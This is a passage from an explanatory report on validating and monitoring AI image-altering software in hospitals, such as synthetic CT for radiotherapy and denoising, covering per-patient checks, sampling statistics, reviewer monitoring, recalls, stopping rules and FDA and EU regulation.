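Errors can also cancel along the beam's path. *Image-based evaluation of a commercial AI synthetic CT generator* (Aire, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared real CTs with synthetic ones from an FDA-cleared TheraPanacea product. The highest values in the hip bones and sacrum differed by about 350 and 450 HU respectively, but the averages for the pelvic structures stayed within about 50 HU. The dose beyond a bone depends mainly on the total density along the path, so the missing extremes may do little harm there, but they matter more when the tumour lies right beside bone or air.

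Metal is harder to reproduce in a synthetic CT. In the same study, the synthetic CTs showed dental implants about 9,000 HU too low on average. They also lacked the streaks that metal causes on a real CT, so the area around the teeth looked cleaner. Some of the prostate patients had radioactive seeds implanted in the gland, and none of the seeds appeared in their synthetic CTs. Aire and colleagues did not calculate doses. They think the seeds may be too small to have much effect on the overall dose, but that dental implants could have a substantial effect for some beam directions.

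### Failures and dose differences in four hospitals

Levardon, Autret and colleagues tested synthetic CT on 42 patients in Angers, France (*Brain MR-only workflow in clinical practice*, 2024). One patient had a metal implant that distorted the MRI, so the researchers had a known failure to look for. The table shows their results beside those of the other three groups.

| Study | Patients | Failures | Dose compared with real CT |
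|---|---|---|---|
| Nella and colleagues, Zurich | 30 brain and pelvis, treated with synthetic CT | None that prevented treatment, after exclusions | Average target dose within about 1% for most patients |
| Levardon and colleagues, Angers | 42 brain | 1 caused by a metal implant | Average error in the target within 1%, except in the implant patient |
| Aire and colleagues, Louisiana | 53 brain and prostate | 7 (13%) produced no synthetic CT | Not calculated |
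| Lee and colleagues, Ohio | 28 brain, 25 with a synthetic CT | Errors where tissue, bone and air meet in 16 of 25 (64%) | Reduced target coverage in examples near the sinuses and skull |

These rates count different things. The seven failures in Louisiana all came from trivial inconsistencies in the image files, such as a value of 0.00000001 where the software expected zero. Such failures are a nuisance but fairly safe, because they produce no image that could be used to plan treatment.

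The Ohio errors are more dangerous because the software did produce an image. The hospital used an older method that matches the patient to an atlas of normal anatomy, so the 64% does not apply to neural networks. But bone and air are hard to tell apart on the MRI itself, and networks have trouble in the same places. In Angers, several patients whose near-maximum dose was off by more than 1% had targets in or near the sinuses. In Zurich, a patient with a target there had a deviation of 3% to 4%.

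One Ohio case shows why someone has to look at the synthetic CT as well as the MRI. Staff had positioned a receiver coil (the antenna that picks up the MRI signal) slightly wrong. The MRI still looked acceptable, but the synthetic CT showed parts of the patient's skin and skull as air. Small oil-filled markers on the treatment mask also disturbed the synthetic CT in all ten patients who had them. In nine of the 25 patients, staff had to realign the images, probably because the patient had moved between MRI sequences.

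### Checks on each patient

*Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (IAEA, 2026), guidance for medical physicists from the UN's nuclear agency, recommends introducing AI as rigorously as a new scanner, with physicists and doctors leading the work together. For synthetic CT, the physicist is also best placed to check individual images.

In Zurich, checking starts with a list of patients for whom the hospital will not rely on synthetic CT. Besides those with an open skull, it includes people with hip implants, people lying in an unusual position, and very large patients whose MRI has artefacts near the target. Everyone else goes through up to four steps:

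1. Staff generate the synthetic CT while the patient is still in the scanner and inspect it for artefacts. If they find a problem, they can repeat the MRI sequence, which takes just over four minutes.
2. After planning, a script replaces the whole body with water and recalculates the dose, keeping the beams the same. The plan passes if the average target dose on the water map is no more than 1% lower or 4% higher than on the synthetic CT.
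3. If it fails and the target is in the pelvis, a physicist outlines air, fat, soft tissue and bone on the MRI and gives each a fixed density. The difference must now be within 2%. The researchers did not use this step for the brain, where they could not reliably separate air from bone on the MRI.
4. If the plan still fails, the patient has a real CT.

The water check is quick enough to run on every patient, but it is crude. Skull weakens a beam more than water does, so replacing it with water raises the calculated dose even when the synthetic CT is correct. Suppose this normal rise is 2.5% for a brain patient. An error that makes the dose on the synthetic CT 3% too high changes the difference to −0.5%, and the plan passes, while an error that makes the dose 2% too low changes it to 4.5%, and the plan fails. In this example, the check is weaker at catching an overestimated dose, which would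 leave the tumour undertreated.

The Zurich researchers set their limits from the largest deviations in 30 earlier patients. None of the 30 patients they then treated had a badly wrong synthetic CT, so the study cannot show how many failures the check would catch. The water map, the four-tissue map and the synthetic CT also all use the MRI's outline of the body, so an error in that outline can make all three calculations wrong.

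An independent dose calculation has a similar weakness. Swiss guidelines recommend one before every intensity-modulated treatment, in which the machine varies the strength of the beam across its width. They allow the two calculations to differ by 3–5%. The check was originally meant to find mistakes in the dose program. If the second program reads the same synthetic CT as the first, it will reproduce any error in the densities.

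Physicists can also set limits on the densities. Aire and colleagues suggest that average densities for large soft tissues should be within about 50 HU of those on a real CT. This limit is useful when a hospital first tests the software, and physicists could turn it into a normal range for each organ for routine use. But in the prostates where the seeds had vanished, the average was off by only about 9 HU, even though the highest value was off by about 9,500 HU, so every one of those images would pass a limit on the average. The patient's record is a much better guide to whether the image should show metal.

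### Checking one synthetic CT with another

A second program can make its own synthetic CT from the same patient's MRI, and software can then compare the doses. Levardon and colleagues did this with three commercial alternatives. One of their measures was gamma analysis, which tolerates small differences in either dose or position. With limits of 1% and 1 mm, a point passes if the other calculation has a nearby point for which

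√((ΔD / 1%)² + (Δr / 1 mm)²) ≤ 1

where ΔD is the difference in dose and Δr is the distance between the points. For example, a point passes if the same dose occurs 0.5 mm away, even if the doses at the identical position differ by 2%. The researchers accepted an image if at least 90% of its points passed.

None of the alternatives clearly identified the metal-implant failure on every measure. One neural network rejected the distorted MRI, which is a useful warning, but it also rejected scans from patients with dental artefacts far from the target. The other network, from TheraPanacea, produced a synthetic CT for the implant patient, and dose comparisons never distinguished that patient from the others. The third program, which assigned fixed densities to a few tissues, was less accurate than the software it was supposed to check, and more than half of the patients failed its gamma comparison.

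The paper reports sensitivities of between 0.94 and 1 for the two networks, with an acceptable image counted as the positive result. This means that the networks passed nearly all the good images. A check that approved every image would score 1, so the sensitivities don't show how many failures the networks caught.

Levardon and colleagues concluded that looking at the synthetic CT was the best way to find the failure. A single known failure is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The finding is still a good reason to keep visual inspection even when two networks agree, since networks trained on similar patients may produce the same error.

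Visual inspection works better here than for the plausible lesions in earlier examples, because the physicist can compare the synthetic CT with the MRI to see whether bone, air and metal are in the right places, rather than having to decide whether a faint spot is real. Density values are harder to judge by eye, so the hospital also needs the dose checks.

### Comparing with imaging at treatment

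Many treatment machines take a cone-beam CT to position the patient. This scan uses X-rays, so it provides evidence about density that is independent of the MRI. Palmér, Persson and colleagues (2018), in *Cone beam CT for QA of synthetic CT in MRI only*, developed a check for prostate treatment and tested it on ten patients. They aligned the cone-beam CT with the synthetic CT, copied the treatment plan onto the cone-beam CT and recalculated the dose. Because cone-beam values can drift, they also scanned a phantom every week to check the values' stability.

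The comparison happens late, when the patient is already on the treatment table. The hospital can still prevent the error if it recalculates the dose before switching on the beam, but if it waits until after the first session, it can only correct the remaining sessions. This check is not possible for some brain treatments, because the machine positions the patient with two flat X-ray images instead of a cone-beam CT.

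The synthetic CT is also used with those flat images to position the patient. Software calculates what an X-ray of the synthetic skull would look like, and staff align the patient to match. In Angers, using synthetic instead of real CT changed the position of the treatment couch by up to 5 mm and its angle by up to 4°, though the median differences were at most 0.8 mm and 1.3°. The fixed-density program gave the best positioning but had performed worst on dose, so a hospital has to test positioning and dose separately.

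### Adapting treatment on the same day

In conventional radiotherapy, days may pass between the scan and the first treatment, so a physicist can request a real CT without much disruption. Same-day adaptive treatment leaves far less time, because the machine scans the patient at the start of a session and staff adjust the plan to that day's anatomy while the patient stays on the table. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* lists synthetic CT in routine use on two MR-linacs, which combine an MRI scanner with a treatment machine, and on Varian's Ethos, which starts from cone-beam CT.

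The bladder fills and the bowel moves during the check, so a long check can make the new plan out of date before treatment begins. The four-tissue check from Zurich is poorly suited to this setting because someone has to draw the outlines by hand.

Dal Bello, Lapaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-specific quality assurance strategies for synthetic computed tomography in magnetic resonance-only radiotherapy*, used a separate neural network to check synthetic CTs of the abdomen on an MR-linac. The doses agreed within 2%. The check took less than ten minutes, though ten minutes is a long time for a patient to lie still. They found the method usable in patients with air pockets or implants, and in scans that included lung. The failure in Angers suggests more caution about implants, although it involved the brain and different software.

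*Development and implementation of an MRI-only simulation, planning, and treatment workflow*, which tested its calculations on nine men with prostate cancer, describes taking the average density of each organ from a synthetic CT and applying it to the organ's outline on the MRI. A physicist can check those few numbers before treatment begins instead of inspecting a new synthetic CT at every session, but a wrong density would then affect every session.

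A repeated error does much more harm than an isolated one. If the dose is 10% off in one of 30 equal sessions, the total is off by about 0.3%. If there are only five sessions, one such error shifts the total by 2%. If the same 10% error occurs in every session, the total is off by 10%, however many sessions there are.

The daily MRI may also differ from the scans on which the hospital tested the software. Aire and colleagues used brain scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, but daily MRI may be taken without one. They did not test whether the difference changes the synthetic CT, and the supplier gave no explicit recommendation. A hospital should include the exact daily sequence in its acceptance test.

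The best arrangement for same-day treatment is strict per-image review, with decisions made beforehand so that staff do not have to invent a fallback while the patient is on the table. Software runs the water calculation, a trained person checks bone, air and the body outline, and treatment starts only if both checks pass. If either fails, staff can use the last approved plan if it still suits the day's anatomy, or postpone the session.

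### When another program reads the altered image

Dose calculation follows known physics, but a neural network that receives an altered image may respond to changes in texture that no person would notice. This may partly explain why the detection program in the Dutch prostate study raised more false alarms on restored scans.

Aire and colleagues ran the same organ-outlining program on real and synthetic CTs of the same patients. It produced different volumes for the brain, the optic nerves, the place where those nerves cross, and several structures in the pelvis. The bladder and rectum can change between scans, but the optic nerves do not, so much of the difference in the head probably comes from the image itself. Outlines of the cochleae and lenses were too unreliable to analyse. Doctors usually draw these structures on the MRI, which avoids the problem.

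Altering an image can also help the program that analyzes it next. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* tested lung CT at very low doses. At the lowest dose, both the program and the radiologists found the most nodules on deep learning reconstructions, although small nodules remained a problem. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the conventional reconstruction is always safer to send to a detection program.

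The effect of denoising can depend on the type of lesion. Chen, Liu and Yang, in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning-based image denoising on low-dose CT*, tested seven denoising networks for lung cancer screening. Denoising brought measurements of nodule size and density closer to those from normal-dose CT and made the risk categories more accurate for solid nodules. Subsolid nodules, which look partly or wholly like faint haze, remained more vulnerable to noise and to biases from the denoising.

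Small changes in measurement matter because screening rules have sharp cut-offs. Under Lung-RADS, a common scheme for lung screening, a solid nodule of 6.2 mm on a first scan normally means another scan in six months. If denoising reduces the measured diameter to 5.8 mm, the next scan is a year away. This 6% drop in diameter lowers the calculated volume by 18%, because volume depends on the cube of the diameter. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* notes that most protocols base follow-up on the single nodule most likely to be cancer, so one wrong measurement can change a patient's care.

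Changing the reconstruction software between two scans can cause a similar error. A nodule may seem to have grown because the new software shows its edge more sharply, or the software may smooth the edge away and hide real growth.

### Why two approvals are not enough

Suppose a denoising program preserves 95 of 100 lesions in one test, and a detection program finds 90 of the same 100 on conventional images in another. If denoising doesn't change which of the preserved lesions the detection program finds, the two programs together will find between 85 and 90. They will find 90 if the five erased lesions are among the ten the detection program would have missed anyway, and 85 if it would have found all five.

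Even that range assumes that the altered texture doesn't affect detection, which neither supplier tested. If the texture reduces detection to 80% of the preserved lesions, the combination finds only 76. Both suppliers' figures would still be true, because the denoising supplier tested whether lesions survive and the detection supplier tested conventional images.

The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, three denoising strengths, two doses and four analysis programs make 24. A supplier cannot test every product that a hospital might connect, and the image file may not contain the information that the analysis program needs to identify the image as altered by software.

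The hospital can reuse the paired images from its acceptance test. It runs the second program on both versions of each scan and compares the results with the reference standard, lesion by lesion. For measurements, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the differences. If denoising changes nodule diameters by +0.1 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, about 95% of the changes will lie between −0.5 and +0.7 mm. Nodules within that range of a cut-off could change category, and a radiologist should measure them on both versions.

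Until the hospital has done this test, it should send the second program the kind of image that the program's supplier tested it on. This requires a conventional series at an adequate dose, which is another reason to keep producing one.

### Screening without a radiologist

Hospitals often rely on a radiologist to see the image eventually, whatever software has handled it, but that is becoming less certain. Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received European certification for software that can report clearly normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. The company's best-known study tested a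 different way of using the software.

Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt this immediately, and its software interprets mammograms without altering them. But if another program had already erased a cancer from the image, Vara's software might classify the examination as clearly normal, and no radiologist would see even the altered image. A hospital that approved image-altering software on the understanding that a radiologist would read every result would have to test that software again before removing the radiologist.

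## Monitoring the software in use and stopping it

A hospital can plan a new test when it deliberately removes the radiologist, but other changes are easier to overlook. When a technologist shortens a protocol, an engineer installs a routine upgrade, or a new clinic starts sending much larger patients, the acceptance test no longer matches what happens on the scanner. Delfino and colleagues point out that regulators reviewing a product before it goes on sale cannot anticipate every use or cause of failure.

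### What changes after the acceptance test

Software can change while its name stays the same. The device database Innolitics describes the 2022 version of GE HealthCare's AIR Recon DL, which reconstructs MRI scans, as using neural networks to remove noise and ringing (false ripples beside sharp edges). The FDA (2025) cleared another version in December 2025, which, according to Innolitics, also uses deep learning to correct the phase of the raw signal. A hospital's tests of the first version do not cover the second. GE HealthCare advertises that hospitals can often get such tools through a software upgrade, so staff may overlook the need for a new test when no new machine is installed.

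Staff also change protocols, often for good reasons. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall syngo.via VB30 or VB40* (2020) concerns Siemens software that makes synthetic CT images from MRI scans. If a user changed the orientation of a standard MRI protocol, for example to reduce artefacts, the software did not detect the change and could produce images with the wrong geometry. If nobody noticed, the planning software could calculate an incorrect treatment. Siemens considered this very unlikely and knew of no case. An acceptance test that used only the standard protocol would not have found the fault.

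RecallCheck, a website that republishes recall notices, describes a Philips CT fault in which the scanner may set its estimate of the patient's size to zero and then choose too low a radiation dose. Noise in the image would normally alert the operator. In a department that denoises every scan, however, the denoised image might look normal, and only someone who opened the conventional series would see the noise.

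Habits change more gradually. Technologists may stop looking at the conventional image, or booking staff may start scheduling patients with newly suspected cancer for a half-dose protocol approved only for follow-up.

### Why a routine phantom can miss hallucinations

Physicists regularly check scanners with phantoms, many of which are simple containers with rods or line patterns inside. These are good for measuring noise, brightness and geometry but poor at provoking hallucinations, because manufacturers train their networks mostly on patient scans, as an abstract from the optics society SPIE notes for two CT products. A network that has learned to draw bowel or cartilage may never do so in an image of a plastic cylinder, and a cylinder with no tumour inside can't show whether the network erases rare ones.

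Phantoms also don't move, so tests on them may miss errors caused by patient movement. AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions* describes tests in which tiny patient movements caused many artefacts in AI-reconstructed images. The researchers worried most about artefacts that radiologists might mistake for disease.

More realistic phantoms help. The CT researchers used a head-shaped phantom with lesion-like objects 5 mm in diameter and scanned it ten times on each of two scanners. Repeated scans let a physicist measure how reliably small objects stay visible, although this phantom represents only one head. Another SPIE abstract describes a study of whether digital phantoms, which exist only as data, can help evaluate AI reconstruction of MRI. The tester knows a digital phantom's true image exactly, which nobody does for a patient.

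A phantom can also miss a problem because something is absent from the scanner during the test. Siemens Healthcare warned in *Customer Information about possible artifacts from over-ear headphones during head examinations* (2023) that grease in the headbands of some MRI headphones could appear as bright dots or lines inside the skull on accelerated scans. The fault did not involve AI, but it produced the kind of false finding that hospitals fear from AI. To check for it, users had to put the headphones on a phantom bottle, run a particular sequence and view the result with extreme brightness settings, which they would have no reason to do unless they already suspected the headphones.

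The hospital should therefore add a replay test, if its scanner allows one. For this test, the hospital keeps the raw measurements from some of the acceptance-test patients and reprocesses them every month. If nobody has changed the software or its settings, the new images should match the earlier ones, apart from any random variation built into the method. The test can reveal an unannounced update, but the hospital still needs the phantom to detect new scanner faults, which don't affect the old measurements.

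Software that synthesises a new type of image is the hardest to monitor. The IAEA explains that the synthetic image replaces the real scan that the hospital would otherwise check it against. The agency recommends testing such software manually, for example with phantoms, because automatic tests are difficult to design.

### A monitoring plan

The plan starts with a register of the software, which should have an entry for each protocol on each scanner. Each entry should list the product, version, strength setting, dose or acceleration, approved uses, date of the last test, and fallback. A physicist compares the register with the scanners' settings every month, and anyone who edits a protocol has to report the change. The IAEA advises repeating acceptance tests as needed after updates, and retesting after major changes such as buying a new scanner that supplies the software with images. If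 a new version fails its tests, the hospital should not release it for clinical use.

The register shows when to test again. To find problems that nobody expected, the hospital needs evidence from patients.

| Source of evidence | What the hospital does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired images | Compares the altered image with a conventional one for a scheduled sample | Lesions that a low dose or a fast scan has hidden in both |
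| Random expert review | Has a specialist check scans that a computer has picked | Rare errors, and plausible ones if the specialist has nothing to compare |
| Rejections and repeat scans | Records each one with the reason, version and scanner | Convincing errors that nobody rejects |
| Later imaging | Looks back when a lesion appears or disappears between scans | Patients who never return, and errors that the same software repeats |
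| Surgery and pathology | Compares the report with what the surgeon or pathologist found | Erased lesions in patients who had no operation or biopsy |
| Incident reports | Collects errors and near misses from staff | Anything that nobody notices or has time to report |

Paired images put no extra burden on patients when the software only denoises a scan taken at the usual dose. For a shortened MRI or a reduced-dose CT, paired images require an extra scan, with the same burdens as in the acceptance test. To avoid the added radiation, the hospital can pair a reduced-dose CT with a standard-dose CT that the patient needs soon afterwards for medical reasons, although the disease may have changed between the two scans.

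Later scans can reveal lesions that the software erased, if someone checks the earlier images. When a metastasis seems new, the radiologist opens the previous conventional series. If the metastasis is visible there but missing from the altered image of the same date, the software probably removed it.

Pathology records are more likely to reveal lesions the software adds than lesions it erases. If the software adds ten false lesions and erases ten real ones, several of the false lesions may lead to biopsies that show healthy tissue, while the erased ones lead to none. From the records alone, the software would then appear only to add lesions.

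Near misses are valuable because the evidence usually still exists. The false cartilage damage in the Bern hip scan would be a near miss if the radiologist corrected it before surgery, with both series still on file. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), which covers AI that interprets images, advises clinicians to report near misses as well as incidents. For altered images, the report should include the software version and settings, both series, the raw measurements, and how the error was found.

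### How many images to check

Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 altered scans a year, checks 300 of them at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A quick approximation for p is 3/n. So after 300 clean checks, the hospital could still have up to about 100 failures a year. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 160 failures a year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 10 failures a year, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean checks, almost a third of a year's scans.

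The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If checkers with a comparison image catch 70% of the errors, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean checks is about 1.4%. The limit rises to about 10% if they see only the altered image and catch 10% of the errors, so there could be 1,000 failures a year despite the same clean result. The calculation also requires independent checks, so 300 slices from ten patients do not count as 300 checks.

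The timing of checks matters as much as their number. A hospital that checks 300 scans a year checks about six a week. If an update starts to damage 10% of the images, the hospital needs 29 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one damaged image. At six a week, that takes five weeks, during which nearly 100 patients will have had a damaged image. If staff instead check the first 30 scans after every update, they have a 96% chance of finding a damaged one, again assuming that they recognise it.

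The hospital must choose the period over which it calculates statistics such as the rejection rate, which the IAEA calls "a balancing act". For example, if reviewers see 20 images a week and normally reject 5% of them, chance alone will produce three or more rejections in about one week out of 13. Monthly totals cause fewer false alarms, but a fault may be weeks old before anyone investigates. The hospital can use both, with a high limit for a single week and a lower one for the monthly average.

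### Why random checks are not enough

Failures are unlikely to be spread evenly among patients. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scans are of people with metal implants. A random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if none of the six shows a failure, the failure rate in this group could plausibly be as high as 39%, or almost 80 patients.

The hospital could instead give 100 of the same 300 checks to the implant group and 200 to everyone else. If none of the checks finds a failure, more than about four failures among the 200 implant scans would be implausible, partly because staff would have checked half of those scans. The result for the other patients would be weaker, with the upper limit on their failure rate rising from about 1% to 1.5%.

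This trade is worthwhile if the danger is concentrated in one group of scans. In an invented example, the software fails on 20% of implant scans and 0.1% of the others, or about 50 scans a year. A random sample of 300 scans has a 22% chance of missing every failure, whereas 100 checks in the implant group would find about 20. The hospital must weight the groups by size when it reports an overall rate, because 20 failures in 300 checks across both groups would otherwise give a rate of almost 7%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

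The high-risk groups should include patients unlike those in the training data, such as children or people with anatomy altered by surgery, and scans with the lowest dose or highest acceleration. They should also include scans that lead directly to an operation or radiotherapy, where even a rare error could do serious harm. Patients with rare tumours are hard to identify in advance, but the pathology department can supply a list a few weeks later. Some of the checks should still be random, because the hospital may have misjudged which groups are at high risk.

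### Checking the reviewers

A hospital that depends on people to reject bad images has to monitor those reviewers as well as the software. The rejection rate alone is ambiguous, because a fall from 5% to 2% may mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking the images.

In segmentation, AI outlines an organ or tumour and a radiologist corrects the outline. Guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) recommends tracking both the overlap between outlines (the Dice coefficient) and the time radiologists spend on corrections. If overlap rises and correction time falls while the AI model stays the same, automation bias may be the reason. When the hospital compares the AI's outline with the one the radiologist finally approves, a radiologist who approves everything unchanged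 produces perfect overlap in almost no time.

The same pattern could also appear because cases have become easier or because radiologists have become faster with the editing tools, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove carelessness.

For altered images, the equivalent warning is that the rejection rate and review time both fall when the software has not changed. A more direct measure is whether the reviewer opened the conventional series, which the viewing software can record. A reviewer who accepts a 300-slice scan after four seconds without opening the conventional series has not compared the two versions. The IAEA also treats a decline in users' interaction with an AI system as a possible sign of complacency.

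When reviewers find fewer errors, planted test cases can help the hospital tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers are paying less attention. The hospital takes images with known errors from its acceptance test and puts them in the review queue under invented patient names. The system must keep these images out of real patients' records and treatment plans, and should tell the reviewer that the case was a test immediately after the decision. Test cases should be rare, because reviewers who expect one every few minutes will behave differently.

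A reviewer's score on a few planted cases is also unreliable. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average will, by chance, catch two or fewer of five planted cases about one time in six. With 20 cases, the same reviewer will catch ten or fewer only about 5% of the time. The hospital should therefore combine several months of results before judging one person, though it can judge the whole group sooner. Managers should also count good images that were wrongly rejected, because reviewers who are rewarded only for catching errors can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual.

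The IAEA warns that an automatic check can fail without anyone noticing, and advises testing it with data that should trigger an alarm. Ideally, the system would prevent clinical use of the AI whenever the check is not running.

### What recall notices contribute

Recalls can alert a hospital to faults it would never find alone, but the notices are hard to search. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall SIGNA Premier* (2021) describes a GE MRI scanner that could leave slices out of 3D images, creating a gap in the anatomy. The record lists software design as the cause and does not mention AI. GE wrote to customers in December 2025 about streaks in PET images from its Omni Legend scanners, and TechNation reports the same official cause. According to an FDA record, Philips warned in April 2026 that certain reconstruction settings could produce wrong values for tissue stiffness on MRI.

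An FDA record for RaySearch's radiotherapy software mentions deep learning, but the fault affected outlines and did not alter the image. A hospital that searched only for "deep learning" could find this notice and miss notices that don't use the term. It should instead search for every scanner model and software version in its register.

None of these notices describes an invented lesion. That is only weak evidence that invented lesions are rare, because someone must notice the error and suspect the software before reporting it. Recalls also suit faults that a manufacturer can correct, such as a program that misreads the scan's orientation, whereas a network that occasionally erases a lesion may be working as designed.

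Notices must also reach the right people. GE addressed its letter about missing slices to the director of radiology and the risk manager or hospital administrator. According to an FDA record, Philips asked hospitals to tell physicians, physicists and dosimetrists (the staff who calculate radiotherapy doses) about a spectral CT fault that could produce wrong results when users mixed data from different scans. The hospital should name one person to receive every notice, check it against the register and confirm that staff have acted.

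Temporary precautions may be needed for a long time. The FDA closed the Siemens recall almost three years after it began, and the missing-slices recall after more than four and a half years. Individual hospitals may have received corrections much sooner, but staff are unlikely to keep following a precaution for years if it depends on everyone remembering a letter. Where possible, the hospital should therefore remove the risky protocol from the scanner.

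### Deciding in advance when to stop

The IAEA recommends stating, for every quality test, how large a deviation requires action and what that action should be. The action can range from recording the deviation to removing the software from use. A hospital might agree on the following rules.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| The version, strength or dose differs from the register | Use the fallback on that scanner until a physicist has repeated the tests |
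| The automatic check stops working | Hold the altered images, or send conventional ones |
| Someone confirms an added or missing structure that could have changed treatment | Stop that use of the software and look for similar cases |
| Failures in one patient group exceed the agreed limit | Exclude that group |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Add a second reviewer or use conventional images while retraining |
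| Serious errors appear in several kinds of examination, or nobody can tell how far a fault extends | Stop the software everywhere |

The IAEA advises generally keeping an AI system out of use after an incident until staff have resolved the cause. This works when the cause is a wrong setting or a bad update. But a hallucination may have no cause that anyone can fix, and the fallback may miss more disease than the software does. After a hallucination, the hospital should stop the affected use while it investigates, then compare the software's failure rate with the fallback's and decide whether to restart, restrict or abandon the software.

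Stopping the software should be easier than restarting it. A technologist should be able to use the fallback for one patient without asking anyone. The radiologist or physicist on duty should be able to stop a protocol on every scanner, including at night, without waiting for the supplier or a committee. Restarting it should require a radiologist and a physicist to repeat the relevant parts of the acceptance test and then both sign.

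If a hospital has shortened its scans to suit the AI, it needs a full-length protocol ready to use when the AI is switched off. Suppose an MRI scan takes 20 minutes with the AI and 30 without. Switching the AI off reduces the number of patients the scanner can take in an eight-hour day from 24 to 16, so the hospital has to postpone eight examinations. The doctors should decide beforehand which examinations can wait.

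The IAEA suggests rehearsing the fallback for critical systems. A rehearsal might show that a conventional protocol has disappeared in an upgrade, or that newer staff have never used it. If the hospital returns to an earlier software version, it should first save any images made since the update, because restoring the old system can delete newer data. When the hospital retires the software, it has to remove it from every device so that nobody uses it by accident.

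### Tracing earlier patients

Stopping the software protects later patients, but earlier ones may already have a wrong report. The hospital should search for affected patients from the date the software last passed a check that would have detected the fault, not from the day someone discovered it. If that check runs monthly, a hospital with 10,000 altered scans a year may have to trace about 830 patients.

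To find affected examinations, a hospital needs a log that links every examination to the scanner, software version, settings and type of image the radiologist received. The labels inside the image files are too unreliable to be the only record. The log should also include the result of any check on the individual image, because a series of failures may show which patients are most at risk.

The hospital can reprocess affected scans only while it still has their raw measurements. If the scanner deletes these after a week and the check runs once a month, the physicist can reprocess less than a quarter of the affected scans. The hospital should either keep the measurements for longer than the interval between checks or archive a conventional series for every patient.

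Radiologists should first reread the scans of patients who are about to have surgery or radiotherapy that relies on the altered image. They should then reread the scans of patients who appeared to be clear of serious disease and have no further appointment, because nothing else is likely to reveal an erased lesion. Patients with another scan due soon can usually wait a little longer. Rereading all 830 scans at ten minutes each would take about 138 hours, so software that compares the two versions of each scan could help to find the most suspicious ones first. Radiologists should still reread a high-risk patient's scan if the software finds nothing suspicious.

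If the report was wrong, the radiologist issues a correction and the patient's doctor explains how the correction affects the patient's care. The hospital may also have to notify the supplier or the regulator. It should mark the altered image as withdrawn but keep it, because investigators will need it and earlier decisions relied on it. Other hospitals that received a copy need to be told that the image has been withdrawn, and staff have to recalculate any tumour measurement or radiation dose that another program calculated from it.

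## What American and European rules require

American and European law both treat image-altering software as a medical device, and most of it must pass an outside review before it goes on sale. The American rules deal mainly with what the manufacturer must show. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will also require human oversight, but not for medical devices until August 2028. Neither system specifies whether someone has to review each altered image.

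### Why the American exemption does not apply

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives recommendations.
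4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Image-altering software does not meet the first criterion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, lists "enhancement" and "manipulation" as examples of image processing that does not qualify. Software that forms images from raw measurements also fails, because the FDA counts a CT scanner and its image-generating software as a system that acquires signals. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes pathology images, so virtual staining is covered too.

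A supplier therefore can't avoid device regulation by promising that a radiologist will approve every image. Human review matters only under the fourth criterion, where the FDA discusses automation bias. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics article to support its concern. The radiology experiments described earlier would have been better evidence, but the dispute doesn't affect software that fails the first criterion.

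The ACR summarises the guidance more narrowly, saying that the FDA still oversees software that analyses images to generate diagnostic recommendations. Someone who read only this summary might think a denoising program was exempt, because it doesn't make recommendations.

Software that uses only a radiologist's written report may be exempt from FDA device regulation, because the FDA treats the report as medical information. If a denoising program erases a metastasis and the radiologist reports a clear liver, an exempt program could then recommend routine follow-up based on that report.

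### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Device regulation does not guarantee evidence for every diagnosis. Delfino and colleagues explain that the FDA sorts devices into three risk classes and that most imaging devices fall into the middle one. These devices usually reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

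The manufacturer's evidence has to support the indication for use, the official statement of what the device is for. Many imaging devices have a very general indication, such as producing images of the whole body in several planes. For these, manufacturers typically submit laboratory measurements and overall assessments of image quality. The FDA also asks for sample clinical images in its guidance for several types of scanner. Manufacturers generally do not submit results for particular clinical tasks.

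A network could therefore obtain clearance for the whole body without anyone measuring whether it preserves 8 mm liver metastases. Comparison with the predicate may not provide this evidence if the predicate also had a general indication, because perhaps nobody measured this for the predicate either.

Delfino and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. It treats similar products consistently, and the FDA considers a clinical study of every possible task more burdensome than necessary. These are fair points, but the approach leaves the hospital to find out whether the software is good enough for its own patients.

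Manufacturers can choose to submit evidence for a specific task and have it added to the indication. The hospital should check the product's summary in the FDA's public database to see whether the indication names the hospital's intended task. If it doesn't, the hospital's acceptance test may be the only direct evidence for that task.

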